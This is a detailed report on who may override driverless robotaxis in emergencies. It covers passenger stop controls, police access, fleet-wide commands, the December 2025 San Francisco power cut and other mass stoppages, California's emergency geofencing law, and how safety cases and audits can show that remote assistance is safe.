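Passengers may need to stop the car immediately if the cabin fills with smoke, another passenger becomes violent, or the car is heading into floodwater that its sensors have not recognised. Braking at 4 m/s², the car could stop from 30 mph in about 22 metres, or a little over three seconds. A designer could provide two controls. "Pull over" would let the software find a good place to stop, while "stop now" would brake firmly in the lane, switch on the hazard lights and unlock the doors. The software should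 be able to delay "stop now" only where stopping would clearly be worse, such as on a railway crossing. Some riders would press it as a joke, but the operator has their account details and can charge them.

Stopping may be the wrong response when the danger is outside the car. Waymo tells riders who feel threatened to call 911 and that the car may stay where it is until police arrive. A rider whose attacker is beside the car would probably prefer it to leave. Remote staff could suggest a way out, but the software should not drive through people standing in front of the car, so a group on foot can trap the car and its passengers. Staff can then help most by keeping the doors locked, staying on the line and giving the police an exact location.

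The operator can also overrule its passengers. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) describes teenagers accused of drinking and shooting water-bead guns during a ride. Their car waited in a parking lot for the San Mateo police. An authority table should list the operator's power to hold a car for the police, because the operator could use it by mistake. Passengers should always be able to get out once the car has stopped, since detaining suspects is a job for the police.

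### Riders who cannot answer

A sleeping passenger can't ask for anything, and may look to a camera or a passer-by like one who has collapsed. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with a rider who dozed off on the way home from a party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. There seems to be no public count of such calls, or of how many of the riders were ill.

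The operator should briefly try to wake the rider before calling for help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 riders fail to respond when they arrive and one of them needs an ambulance. Calling 911 every time would send crews to 999 people who are only asleep. If a loud alert and a voice call wake 95% of the sleepers within a minute, the number of needless calls falls to about 50, and the person who is ill waits one minute longer. The operator should skip this step if the rider shows signs of distress, such as laboured breathing or a fall from the seat. If the car is still moving, staff should ask the dispatcher whether to stop and wait for an ambulance or to drive towards one.

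### Fast access and the risk of misuse

Time spent checking an officer's identity delays the ambulance, but a check that anyone can pass makes the car easy to steal. The details Waymo requests from callers mainly identify the car, since anyone can read its number plate and make up a name and agency. Staff can add a stronger check without much delay by looking at the caller through the car's cameras, or by having the police dispatcher confirm the request on a known number.

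The amount of checking should depend on the command. Staff can agree to keep a car stopped without any check, because people can already stop one themselves. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A request to move the car a few metres at walking pace, with the software still detecting people, needs little more than a camera view of who is asking. Manual control justifies a firmer check, and the operator can limit the damage from a mistake by capping the speed. A cap of 15 mph would hardly have slowed the officer in Austin, who only had to reach a nearby garage, but it would make a stolen car much less useful.

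Unlocking a car for someone posing as an officer puts property at risk and, if the car is occupied, may let an attacker reach the rider. Staff should therefore speak to the rider and confirm the officer's identity before they unlock the doors, unless there is a fire or someone is hurt.

All of these checks need a working connection, as does Waymo's manual mode, which remote staff have to authorise. A disaster that brings down the mobile network could therefore prevent an officer from driving the car manually. In its guide, Waymo tells responders who can't reach the company in an emergency to move the car by any appropriate means, and warns that this will probably damage its sensors.

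A local override that works without a network would be better. Firefighters take control of lifts in many buildings with a special key, although anyone who obtains a copy can do the same. A robotaxi could reduce that risk by accepting a key only when it has lost its connection, keeping to a low speed, and recording who used the key.

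## Controlling the whole fleet at once

An officer with a key can move one stranded robotaxi, but a fire or a flood may require hundreds of them to change their behavior at once. The fleet operator can send one command to every car, and public authorities can order the operator to send it. A mistaken command also reaches every car, so the operator has to decide in advance who may issue each command and how quickly it should take effect.

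### Six commands for a fleet

The table shows a reasonable arrangement. The two-minute limit comes from California law, and the other times are rough estimates for cars that are still connected.

| Command | Who decides | How fast it takes effect | Passengers already on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause dispatch | Operator's duty manager, or software when requests for help surge | Seconds | Finish their trips |
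| Avoid an area | Operator, or an emergency official through the operator | Operator directs the fleet within two minutes; leaving takes longer | Take another route, or get out at the edge of the area |
| Lower speed | Operator; a regulator can also require it | Seconds | Arrive later |
| Stop | Duty manager, with a second person's approval | Seconds to minutes, as each car finds a place | Hear from staff, and may get out |
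| Roll back software | Senior engineer, with a second person's approval | Hours to days | Finish their trips before the car changes version |
| Withdraw from service | Operator, or a regulator that suspends the permit | Hours | Finish their trips, or get out at a safe place |

Pausing dispatch means no longer sending cars to new passengers. An unnecessary pause costs some fares but endangers nobody, so software can trigger it without waiting for a manager. A fleet-wide "stop" is much riskier. It should have each car find its own stopping place, because braking immediately might be harmless on a quiet street but very dangerous on a bridge. Withdrawal brings the cars back to their depots, which works only if the depots have room and power.

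Rolling back software returns every car to an earlier version. A car can't safely change versions while driving, and a large fleet takes time to update. Waymo needed 12 days to install its school bus fix on about 3,000 cars. Rolling back also restores any faults the newer version corrected, so it is often better to lower the cars' speed or avoid the affected roads first.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

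On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that they may go, and wait at the junction for a reply. Waymo (2026) described the day's events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

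| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | First signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
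| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a stop in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both count the stops as cars and describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of Waymo cars that drove in the area.

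More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and that first responders moved a car twice. The total includes some stops that congestion or other drivers caused, so it overstates how often dark signals stopped cars.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The software could evidently handle most such signals. The company blames a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. It had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

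A queue like this can grow even if demand is only slightly above capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants can answer 140 requests a minute and 145 arrive. After 55 minutes, the time between the surge and Waymo's suspension of rides, 275 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about two minutes to reach an assistant. The waiting cars block junctions across the city, even though each one is behaving cautiously.

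Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called the event an "operational management failure". Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith was speculating before Waymo published its explanation, but the suggestion fits the backlog Waymo later described.

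Smith also questions whether a car that waits in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should count as Level 4. That level requires the car to reach a safe stop by itself, and a car that stands at a junction where the traffic lights are out until someone answers its request for help has arguably not done so. The power cut is therefore evidence about the driving system's abilities as well as about staffing.

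According to SFCTA, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In its filing, Waymo declined to speculate about the crews' experience. It argued that the event raised no safety issue for the commission to address in its new rules, which is hard to accept given the ambulance delay alone.

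It is not entirely clear who decided to withdraw the cars. Waymo says it paused service as city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, then told the cars to park so that it could return them to depots "in waves". Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned a Waymo chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, according to Lightsource. Both accounts could be true, but a city should not have to depend on its mayor being able to reach a company executive by phone.

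Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. The alert should shorten the 55 minutes if someone has authority to act on it. Marking a region addresses the cause of the queue, but a car there that mistakes a working red light for a dark one may then be less likely to ask for confirmation. The marking should therefore expire unless staff renew it, and a car that sees other lights working nearby should still ask.

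Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote staff. California has since taken a small step in this direction. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 testing rules, requires companies to explain how they decide how many remote assistants must be available, but it sets no minimum number or maximum waiting time.

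### Wuhan, the Fourth of July and the November flood

A more abrupt stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the road. Caixin Global (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. and that the authorities and Apollo Go sent people to the cars.

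Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. They could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. One passenger described sitting on a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides. The passenger says calls to the number on the car's screen kept cutting off, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Police reported no injuries, though *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of vehicles running into the stopped cars.

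"System failure" is too vague to guide a designer, because a lost connection, a bad update or a faulty server message could each have stopped the cars, and each has a different remedy. Designers can learn more from the passengers' experience. A car that stops in a fast lane leaves its passengers with no safe exit, and a help line that works for one stranded car may fail when 100 need it.

The trouble in San Francisco on July 4, 2026 had several causes. More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). KQED (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked it for hours. *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that dozens stalled in the gridlock after the show and several ran out of battery.

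Human drivers were stuck too. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reports heavy gridlock and public questions about the city's crowd planning, so the robotaxis probably worsened a jam that would have formed anyway. Since the date was fixed, Waymo could have anticipated much of this, limited the number of cars near the waterfront, and charged their batteries beforehand.

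On November 18, 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused rides at about 11 a.m. The smaller fleet meant fewer cars could get stuck before the pause.

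### Why a fleet's errors coincide

Suppose that each of 1,000 human drivers has a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck at any given moment, independently of the others. On average, one driver is stuck, and the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about one in nine million. Now suppose that 1,000 robotaxis share a fault that strands all of them at once for one-thousandth of the time. The average is still one stuck car, but all 1,000 are stranded for about nine hours a year. A safety report that gave only the average would not show this difference.

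Errors coincide partly because the cars run identical software. When a traffic light is out, some human drivers hesitate and others go, but cars running the same software version tend to respond the same way. A single defect can also affect every car. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). But one correction can also improve every car, while nobody can retrain every human driver in a city overnight.

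Shared networks are another reason. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes its delays to the backlog, so lost connections may have played little part that day. An earthquake could be much worse, because it might damage the network, the traffic lights and the roads together. Cars would then need unusual amounts of help but could not request it.

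Waymo's roughly 70 on-duty remote assistants serve its whole American fleet, so a surge of requests in San Francisco could delay help for a car in another city. An operator could limit this by reserving some assistants for each region, but some would then sometimes sit idle while others were overloaded.

Cars that stop close together also obstruct each other. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. Ten stopped cars spread across the city would only have been a nuisance, so a fleet operator should count stopped cars by district as well as in total.

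### California's emergency geofencing message

Since July 1, 2026, California has given emergency officials a way to move a fleet without calling a chief executive. An emergency geofencing message directs driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* reproduces the law, which works as follows:

1. A public agency tells the company that it wants to start sending messages. The company then has 30 business days to provide whatever the agency needs to send them.
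2. In an emergency, an official sends a message by any commonly available means. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders may all do so.
3. The message identifies the location, for example by address, intersection or coordinates, and states how long the restriction will initially last.
4. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
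5. The official can extend the restriction if the emergency continues.

The company must send the direction within two minutes, but the cars may not leave the area until well after that. A car 800 metres inside the area and travelling at 15 mph needs another two minutes to get out, even if nothing blocks its way. If it is stuck in traffic or has lost its connection, it may stay much longer.

An earlier, stricter draft of the state's rules (California DMV, 2026) defined the area as one where driverless operation "is prohibited" until the agency that issued the message allowed it to resume. Commenters objected that this went beyond the law. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department agreed and changed the definition to match the company's duty to "issue direction". However, when the department announced the rules in April 2026, it said that any car already inside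 the area "must exit" and that violations could lead to restrictions or suspension.

The adopted text doesn't guarantee that the street will be empty two minutes after a fire chief sends a message, though a chief who relied on the announcement might assume so. A good operator would tell the chief when each car has received the direction, when the last one has left, and where any remaining cars are, so that the chief could send someone to move them.

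A message that gives only an address or an intersection doesn't tell the company how far away its cars must stay, so agencies should include a radius or a boundary. The law also doesn't specify how a company should check that a message is genuine. A forged one could clear a district of robotaxis and strand people who were relying on them to get home, so the agency and the company should agree on a way to verify messages during the 30-day setup.

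Passengers need a separate rule. A car should normally take them out of the area, but someone who lives there may want to get out and walk home, which could be dangerous near a fire or a shooting. The operator should ask the official whether people may enter on foot. The official should also be able to let particular cars in, because a rider waiting inside for a pickup may have no other way to leave.

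Officials may not be able to use these messages for every kind of jam. The law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. A power cut easily fits that definition, but a crowd leaving a fireworks show that the city planned months earlier may not qualify until someone needs an ambulance. After July 4, Lurie wrote to the state that "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", KQED reports.

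### What the regulator can restrict

The DMV's own powers work more slowly and last longer. For companies with testing permits, the California DMV lists four kinds of restriction: fewer cars in an area, a smaller operating domain (places, types of road and weather), shorter hours, and a requirement to have a person in the car under certain conditions. The list is not exhaustive, and the department's announcement also mentions speed limits.

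Restrictions suit problems that affect only part of a service. If the cars repeatedly failed in heavy rain, for example, the department could keep them off the road in storms and let them run on dry days. A company can have a restriction lifted by submitting data that convinces the department the problem has been corrected.

The department can also suspend or revoke a permit. It normally gives 15 days' written notice, but it must act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can demand a hearing. After an immediate suspension, the company still has to take its cars off the road, and hundreds of them may be carrying passengers. Stopping them all where they are could be more dangerous than letting them finish their trips, so the company needs a withdrawal plan before it receives such an order.

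China responded to the Wuhan stoppage by suspending new robotaxi licences and stopping companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). These limits cap how many cars could stop at once, but they don't prevent another mass stoppage among the cars already on the road.

Regulators also need data that reveals mass stoppages. California's new monthly reports include whether several of a company's cars blocked a lane within 50 metres of each other at the same time. This would identify a cluster like the one in North Beach, but not 100 cars that stopped at the same time at 100 different junctions. The department could still find those by comparing the time and location in each report.

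### Guarding against a mistaken fleet-wide stop

An operator can send a command to a few cars first and see what happens before sending it to the rest. The main drawback is that the remaining cars keep driving in the meantime, which matters if the danger is real.

An example with invented numbers shows when it is worth waiting before stopping the whole fleet. A fleet has 4,000 cars on the road, and a manager believes a software fault is making them dangerous. If the manager is right, the fleet will have one serious crash for every 1,000 hours of driving. Stopping a car in traffic carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash. The operator could stop 40 cars first and wait one minute before stopping the rest.

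If the alarm is real, the other 3,960 cars drive for an extra minute each, or 66 hours in total, which adds about 0.07 expected crashes. If the alarm is false and staff notice within the minute, they avoid 3,960 needless stops and about 0.4 expected crashes. Stopping the fleet in stages is therefore better only if the chance of a false alarm is above about one in seven. A manager who has just watched several cars run red lights should stop the whole fleet at once, while one with only an ambiguous dashboard reading should start with 40 cars.

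Requiring a second person to approve the command catches some mistakes before they reach any car. If approval takes 20 seconds, it adds about 0.02 expected crashes when the alarm is real, about a third as many as the one-minute wait adds. The second person needs evidence that doesn't come from the first, such as live video from several cars. The screen should also show how many cars the command will affect, how many carry passengers and how many are on fast roads, since someone who meant to stop one district may have selected the whole country. If nobody responds within 30 seconds, the first person should be able to proceed alone, and the system should log that they did.

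The amount of checking should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Pausing dispatch needs no second approval, but resuming service after a stop does, because the original danger may still be there. Returning cars in waves, as Waymo did after the power cut, keeps them from all reaching the depot at once.

New software should go out in stages too. If 5% of the cars receive a release a week before the others, a serious fault may appear while most of the fleet is still running the earlier version. This works best for faults that show up often. In a week, 200 cars may encounter too few stopped school buses to reveal a fault in how the software handles them, so the operator still needs to test rare situations in simulation.

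These safeguards apply only to commands that somebody gives, and nobody ordered Waymo's cars to block junctions in December 2025. Engineers also have to look for rules inside each car that could stop the whole fleet, such as "stop if the server does not reply" or "wait until an assistant answers". For each rule, they should simulate every car in a city following it at the same moment. If stopped cars fill the junctions in the simulation, the rule should have the car do something else, such as drive on to the nearest legal parking space if it can still do so safely.

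## Arguing that the arrangement is safe

Once an operator has decided who may command its cars and who may refuse, it still has to convince a reviewer that the arrangement is safe. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It splits one broad claim into narrower ones until test results or records can support each of them. Operators of railways, oil platforms and nuclear plants were writing safety cases long before driverless cars existed.

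### Splitting the claim about overrides

The broad claim about overrides is that no intervention, refusal or failure to intervene creates an unreasonable risk. It must cover failures to intervene because in crashes like the one in Tempe, nobody gave the car a wrong command. The table splits the claim into five narrower ones.

| Subject | Claim | What would disprove it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
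| Requests | The car asks for help when it should, and a person replies before waiting becomes dangerous | A car enters a closed lane without asking | Replay of known incidents; simulated surges in requests |
| Answers | People rarely answer a safety-relevant question wrongly | An agent reports that a school bus has no active signals when it does | Audited sessions; recorded scenes with known answers |
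| Vetoes | The checker rejects dangerous commands and seldom rejects safe ones | A car accepts a path that ends in a fence | Fault injection; simulation |
| Stops | Stopping, and moving again afterwards, endangers people less than the alternatives | A car pulls over with someone underneath | Track tests; records of every unplanned stop |
| Lost links | The car can reach a minimal risk condition wherever the connection fails | A car stops on railway tracks when its link drops | Deliberate disconnection during manoeuvres |

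A safety argument should list, for each claim, the other claims it relies on. Such a list would have shown a reviewer that Uber's software and its operator each relied on the other.

Claims about stopping need the same scrutiny. In its letter to Senator Markey, which his office published with Interiano's, Waymo wrote that alerts about a possible collision should reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds, but that its cars are designed to pull over with or without the operator's confirmation. Pulling over is sensible after two cars bump on a fast road. After a car hits a pedestrian, it could repeat the movement that made the Cruise crash so much worse, unless the software first confirms that nobody is under the car. Waymo may well have such a check, but it doesn't mention one in the letter. The safety case should include track tests with a dummy lying low against the car, where Cruise's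 software failed to keep detecting the woman.

### Where the evidence comes from

Fault injection means deliberately causing an error to see how the system responds. Engineers can take a recorded approach to a stopped school bus, replace the agent's correct answer with a wrong one, and see whether the car moves. They can also delay a command by ten seconds, send it twice or address it to the wrong car. These tests give the most direct evidence about vetoes because the engineers know that every injected command is wrong and can count each one the car carries out as a miss.

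Replay runs new software on old sensor recordings. It is inexpensive and uses data from real streets, so it is a good way to check whether the latest version would have asked for help where an earlier version did not. It becomes unreliable once the new software acts differently from the car that made the recording, because a cyclist in the recording, for example, still reacts to what the original car did. A simulated cyclist can react to the new software's actions, but engineers then have to show that simulated cyclists behave like real ones.

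In an audited session, a qualified person reviews what an agent saw and decides what the right answer was. Companies already have much of the material for this. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, Waymo's team leads review samples, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens. After a session ends, May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streamed to the assistant, so its auditors must rely on the screen recording, which shows what the assistant saw but may not show what the assistant missed. If a parked van hid a school bus's stop arm, an auditor watching the same picture will agree with the wrong answer. The auditor therefore needs another camera angle, footage from a few seconds later or an outside source, such as the enforcement cameras on Austin's school buses.

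Engineers test for lost links by cutting the connection at the worst moments, such as halfway through a path that an assistant has just approved, and recording where the car ends up. ISO (2025) has published a standard on remote support for low-speed automated vehicles that covers test procedures, logging and delay. It limits both the delay and how far out of position a vehicle may be because of it. Most robotaxis go too fast for the standard to apply, but a limit on position error would suit them, since the same delay matters far more at 40 mph than at 4.

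Road data is the only evidence gathered in the conditions the fleet actually drives in. But the most dangerous situations are rare, and an operator can't wait for enough of them to happen before deciding whether the cars are safe.

### What the standards ask for

The best-known standard for this kind of argument is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. The standard contains long lists of topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment of the safety case. It does not set a required crash rate or a minimum number of miles driven.

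One of the most useful requirements in UL 4600 is for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds once the cars are on the road. For remote assistance, an operator could track the share of audited answers that were wrong and the longest time a car waited for a reply. If the safety case is based on one wrong answer in 1,000 and auditors find three in 1,000, the claim has failed even if nobody has been hurt. The operator then has to fix the problem or change the argument. The standard lets the developer set the target, and a company could conform with one that is too lax, so a reviewer has to assess the target as well as the evidence.

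AVSC's remote assistance practice, a 25-page document from November 2023, is much narrower. It defines remote assistance, gives examples of what may trigger a request and what data the car could send, and makes suggestions about training. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes one of its examples, in which temporary lane markings lead a car onto the shoulder around construction equipment. The car would not normally drive there, so it sends a request for a person to confirm that it may.

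According to AutoVision News, the practice treats remote assistance as not safety-critical because the vehicle keeps full responsibility for driving safely. Koopman, who called the document "useful and timely", told the outlet that frequent requests might be a problem for a company's costs but not for safety. He saw danger in a car that is confused and does not request help. That danger is why the safety case needs a claim about requests. But the Austin car did request help, and then acted on a wrong answer. A company that classifies answers as not safety-critical has little reason to measure how often they are wrong.

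The classification has spread beyond the United States, since proposed guidance for the UN's rules on automated driving cites the AVSC practice (GlobalAutoRegs). AVSC (2026) published a second practice in August, covering the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants and the human factors that affect their performance. These subjects are more closely related to how often assistants make mistakes than the classification is.

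California now requires a description of a safety case with applications for driverless testing and for deployment, the stage at which a company can offer its service to the public. The California DMV lists 14 elements that it must cover, from the operating domain to cybersecurity. The ninth is remote operations, and there the company must describe:

- what triggers a request for help, and how quickly people respond
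- what data the remote person sees, and how it helps them understand the scene
- the average and maximum latency, and the tests showing that operations are robust at those delays
- how it trains remote staff

This is more than some companies have told the public, since Aurora and Tesla gave Senator Markey no latency figures. The list still omits the share of answers that are wrong and how often the car rejects an answer.

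The same rules require every remote assistant to be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. Of the seven companies that answered Markey, only Motional described such a power. It is valuable at an emergency scene, but using it on a fast road could leave the car stopped in a lane open to traffic. The safety case therefore needs evidence about when assistants use it and what happens behind the car when they do.

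The California DMV wants companies to explain how their evidence supports the argument, but it does not require them to submit all of that evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". In its statement of reasons, the department also acknowledges that no single overarching safety standard exists for driving systems, so each company has to name the standards it used. For deployment, the department may consult outside experts. They would need access to the test results to confirm that the checker rejected 280 of 300 bad commands, because a description of the evidence can show only that the argument has no missing steps.

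### What TÜV SÜD examined at Waymo

The most thorough outside review of a remote assistance programme so far is the audit that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, carried out for Waymo. Waymo (2025) announced the results in November. The auditors looked at training and daily practice, spent several days at a remote assistance site, and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC document. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, they also reviewed cybersecurity.

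TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's safety case programme. It reviewed how the company writes claims, identifies evidence and manages the process, and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies consistently. Waymo reports that the programme follows AVSC's guidance on assessing safety cases and satisfies ISO 15026-2, an international standard for structuring such arguments.

These audits are useful because a company with poor training records or no consistent way of handling evidence would probably have failed them. But they examined Waymo's processes, and a sound process can still produce wrong answers. In December, soon after the announcement, requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco. In January, an agent in Michigan wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals. Neither event means that TÜV SÜD made a mistake.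 The auditors compared Waymo's practices with a document about definitions, triggers and training, and a company can follow that document and still have too few agents when requests surge.

An audit can also cover the product. TÜV SÜD's earlier evaluation of Waymo's programme for emergency crews included closed-course tests. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reports that these tests confirmed the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. This is stronger evidence because someone watched the cars do it, but it is limited to the scenes on the course and the software of that time. Two years later, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet for faults that included failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

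The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, recommends a more demanding test, in which regulators ask whether a service has passed a safety case audit by competent, qualified and independent auditors. Approving how a company manages its safety cases would not fully meet this test, because the auditor also has to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A future audit of remote assistance could do this by drawing a random sample of answers, determining how many were wrong, and injecting known errors to see how many the car rejects.

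### An error model for remote answers

A simple model shows which of these measurements matters most. The rate of unsafe acts that remote answers cause is:

$$u = q \times e \times m$$

Here $u$ is the number of unsafe acts per mile, $q$ is the number of safety-relevant answers per mile, $e$ is the share of those answers that are wrong, and $m$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker misses.

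Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet gets one safety-relevant answer per 1,000 miles, that one answer in 1,000 is wrong, and that the checker misses one wrong answer in ten. Then:

$$u = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The fleet commits one unsafe act per 10 million miles. If the checker can't recognise that kind of error at all, $m$ is 1 and the rate rises to one per million miles. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it drove more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, the two rates give 0.4 and 4 unsafe acts a week, or about 21 and 208 a year.

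In real fleets, the checker can recognise some errors but not others. The table adds a case that mixes both kinds, and one in which a second agent checks every answer.

| Assumption | Unsafe acts per million miles | Per week at 4 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Checker misses one wrong answer in ten | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| One wrong answer in five is of a kind the checker cannot recognise; it misses one in ten of the rest | 0.28 | 1.1 |
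| Checker cannot recognise any wrong answer, but a second agent checks each one; half of all errors come from a poor view they share | 0.5 | 2 |
| Checker cannot recognise any wrong answer | 1 | 4 |

In the second row, the errors that the checker can't recognise are a fifth of the total but cause about 70% of the unsafe acts, so improving the checker's distance calculations would achieve little. The operator would gain more from the rule that no remote answer can release a car against a signal the car has detected.

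The multiplication also assumes that the scenes that confuse people are no harder than average for the checker. That is doubtful, because low sun or a badly parked truck can mislead both a person and the checker. Engineers who measure $m$ by injecting errors into ordinary scenes will probably underestimate it. They should also test the checker on scenes that real agents got wrong. The fleet in this example would produce about 200 of those a year, enough for a useful test.

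The model leaves out cases where the car needs help but doesn't request it. If these failures led to one dangerous act per million miles, they would add ten times as many unsafe acts as the first row of the table. The operator has to look for them separately, by searching its recordings for moments when the car should have registered uncertainty but didn't.

An unsafe act does not always cause a crash, as the school bus incident in Austin shows. But a reviewer should not discount the risk by assuming that most unsafe acts end well. The Center for Auto Safety defines risk as a combination of consequence and likelihood, and adds that either one may make a risk unacceptable. Passing a bus that is loading children could be unacceptable because of the possible consequence alone.

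### How many answers to audit

If an auditor reviews 100 answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 2% or even 3%. The rule of three gives a quick way to work out how much a clean record proves. When the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out an error rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

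$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For an error rate of one in 1,000, $n$ is about 3,000, so an operator needs about 3,000 audited answers without an error to support the model's assumption about wrong answers. If one error turns up, the operator needs about 4,700 answers in total, and with two errors, about 6,300.

This is well within reach for a large fleet. In the example above, 4 million miles produce 4,000 safety-relevant answers a week, so a company would have enough in less than six days if it audited them all, or in about 75 weeks if it audited 1%. At the same rate of requests, a company that has driven only the 50,000 test miles that California requires before most car developers can apply for deployment would have 50 answers. Even if all 50 were correct, the company could only claim an error rate below about 6%.

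The 3,000 answers an auditor reviews need to be answers to safety-relevant requests. A random sample of Waymo's requests will mostly contain questions about untidy cabins and blocked pick-up areas. If one request in 200 is safety-relevant, a sample of 3,000 will include only about 15 of them. Finding no errors in those 15 answers is compatible with an error rate of 18% on safety-relevant requests.

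Even "safety-relevant" is too broad a category, because an agent may be excellent at judging construction cones but poor at spotting folded-out stop arms, which rarely appear. To support an error rate of one in 1,000 for school buses with active signals, an operator needs 3,000 answers about those buses. It is unlikely to get that many from the road in a reasonable time, so most would have to come from recorded scenes that it mixes into the live queue. The agents must not be able to tell which scenes are recorded, or they will look more carefully at those.

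The rule also assumes that the answers are independent and that nothing changes while the company collects them. Three thousand answers from ten agents are weak evidence about the rest of the workforce. If the company rewrites the question, changes the camera view or moves the work to a new centre, the old answers come from a system that is no longer in use. Restarting the count after every small change would be too strict, but the company should explain why it thinks the earlier evidence still applies.

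Finally, one wrong answer in 1,000 may be too many. If the checker can't recognise the error, that rate leads to four unsafe acts a week, as shown in the last row of the table. Reducing this to 0.4 a week through better answers alone would require an error rate of one in 10,000, and about 30,000 error-free answers as evidence for that rate.

### Comparing the evidence for machines and for people

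Engineers can test a machine veto much more easily than they can test a person. They can run the same checker through a million scenes overnight, change one condition and run them all again. If they inject 300 wrong commands and the checker misses 20, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten commands of that kind. They can measure false vetoes the same way by giving it safe commands. The difficulty is choosing commands and scenes that resemble what the fleet will meet, since a checker can catch every error the engineers thought of and may still miss others.

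An agent can't answer a million questions overnight, and their accuracy may depend on how tired they are, how busy the centre is and whether they know someone is watching. A test at the start of a shift can't show how they will perform eight hours later. So evidence about agents has to come mainly from their ordinary work, and operators have to keep collecting it.

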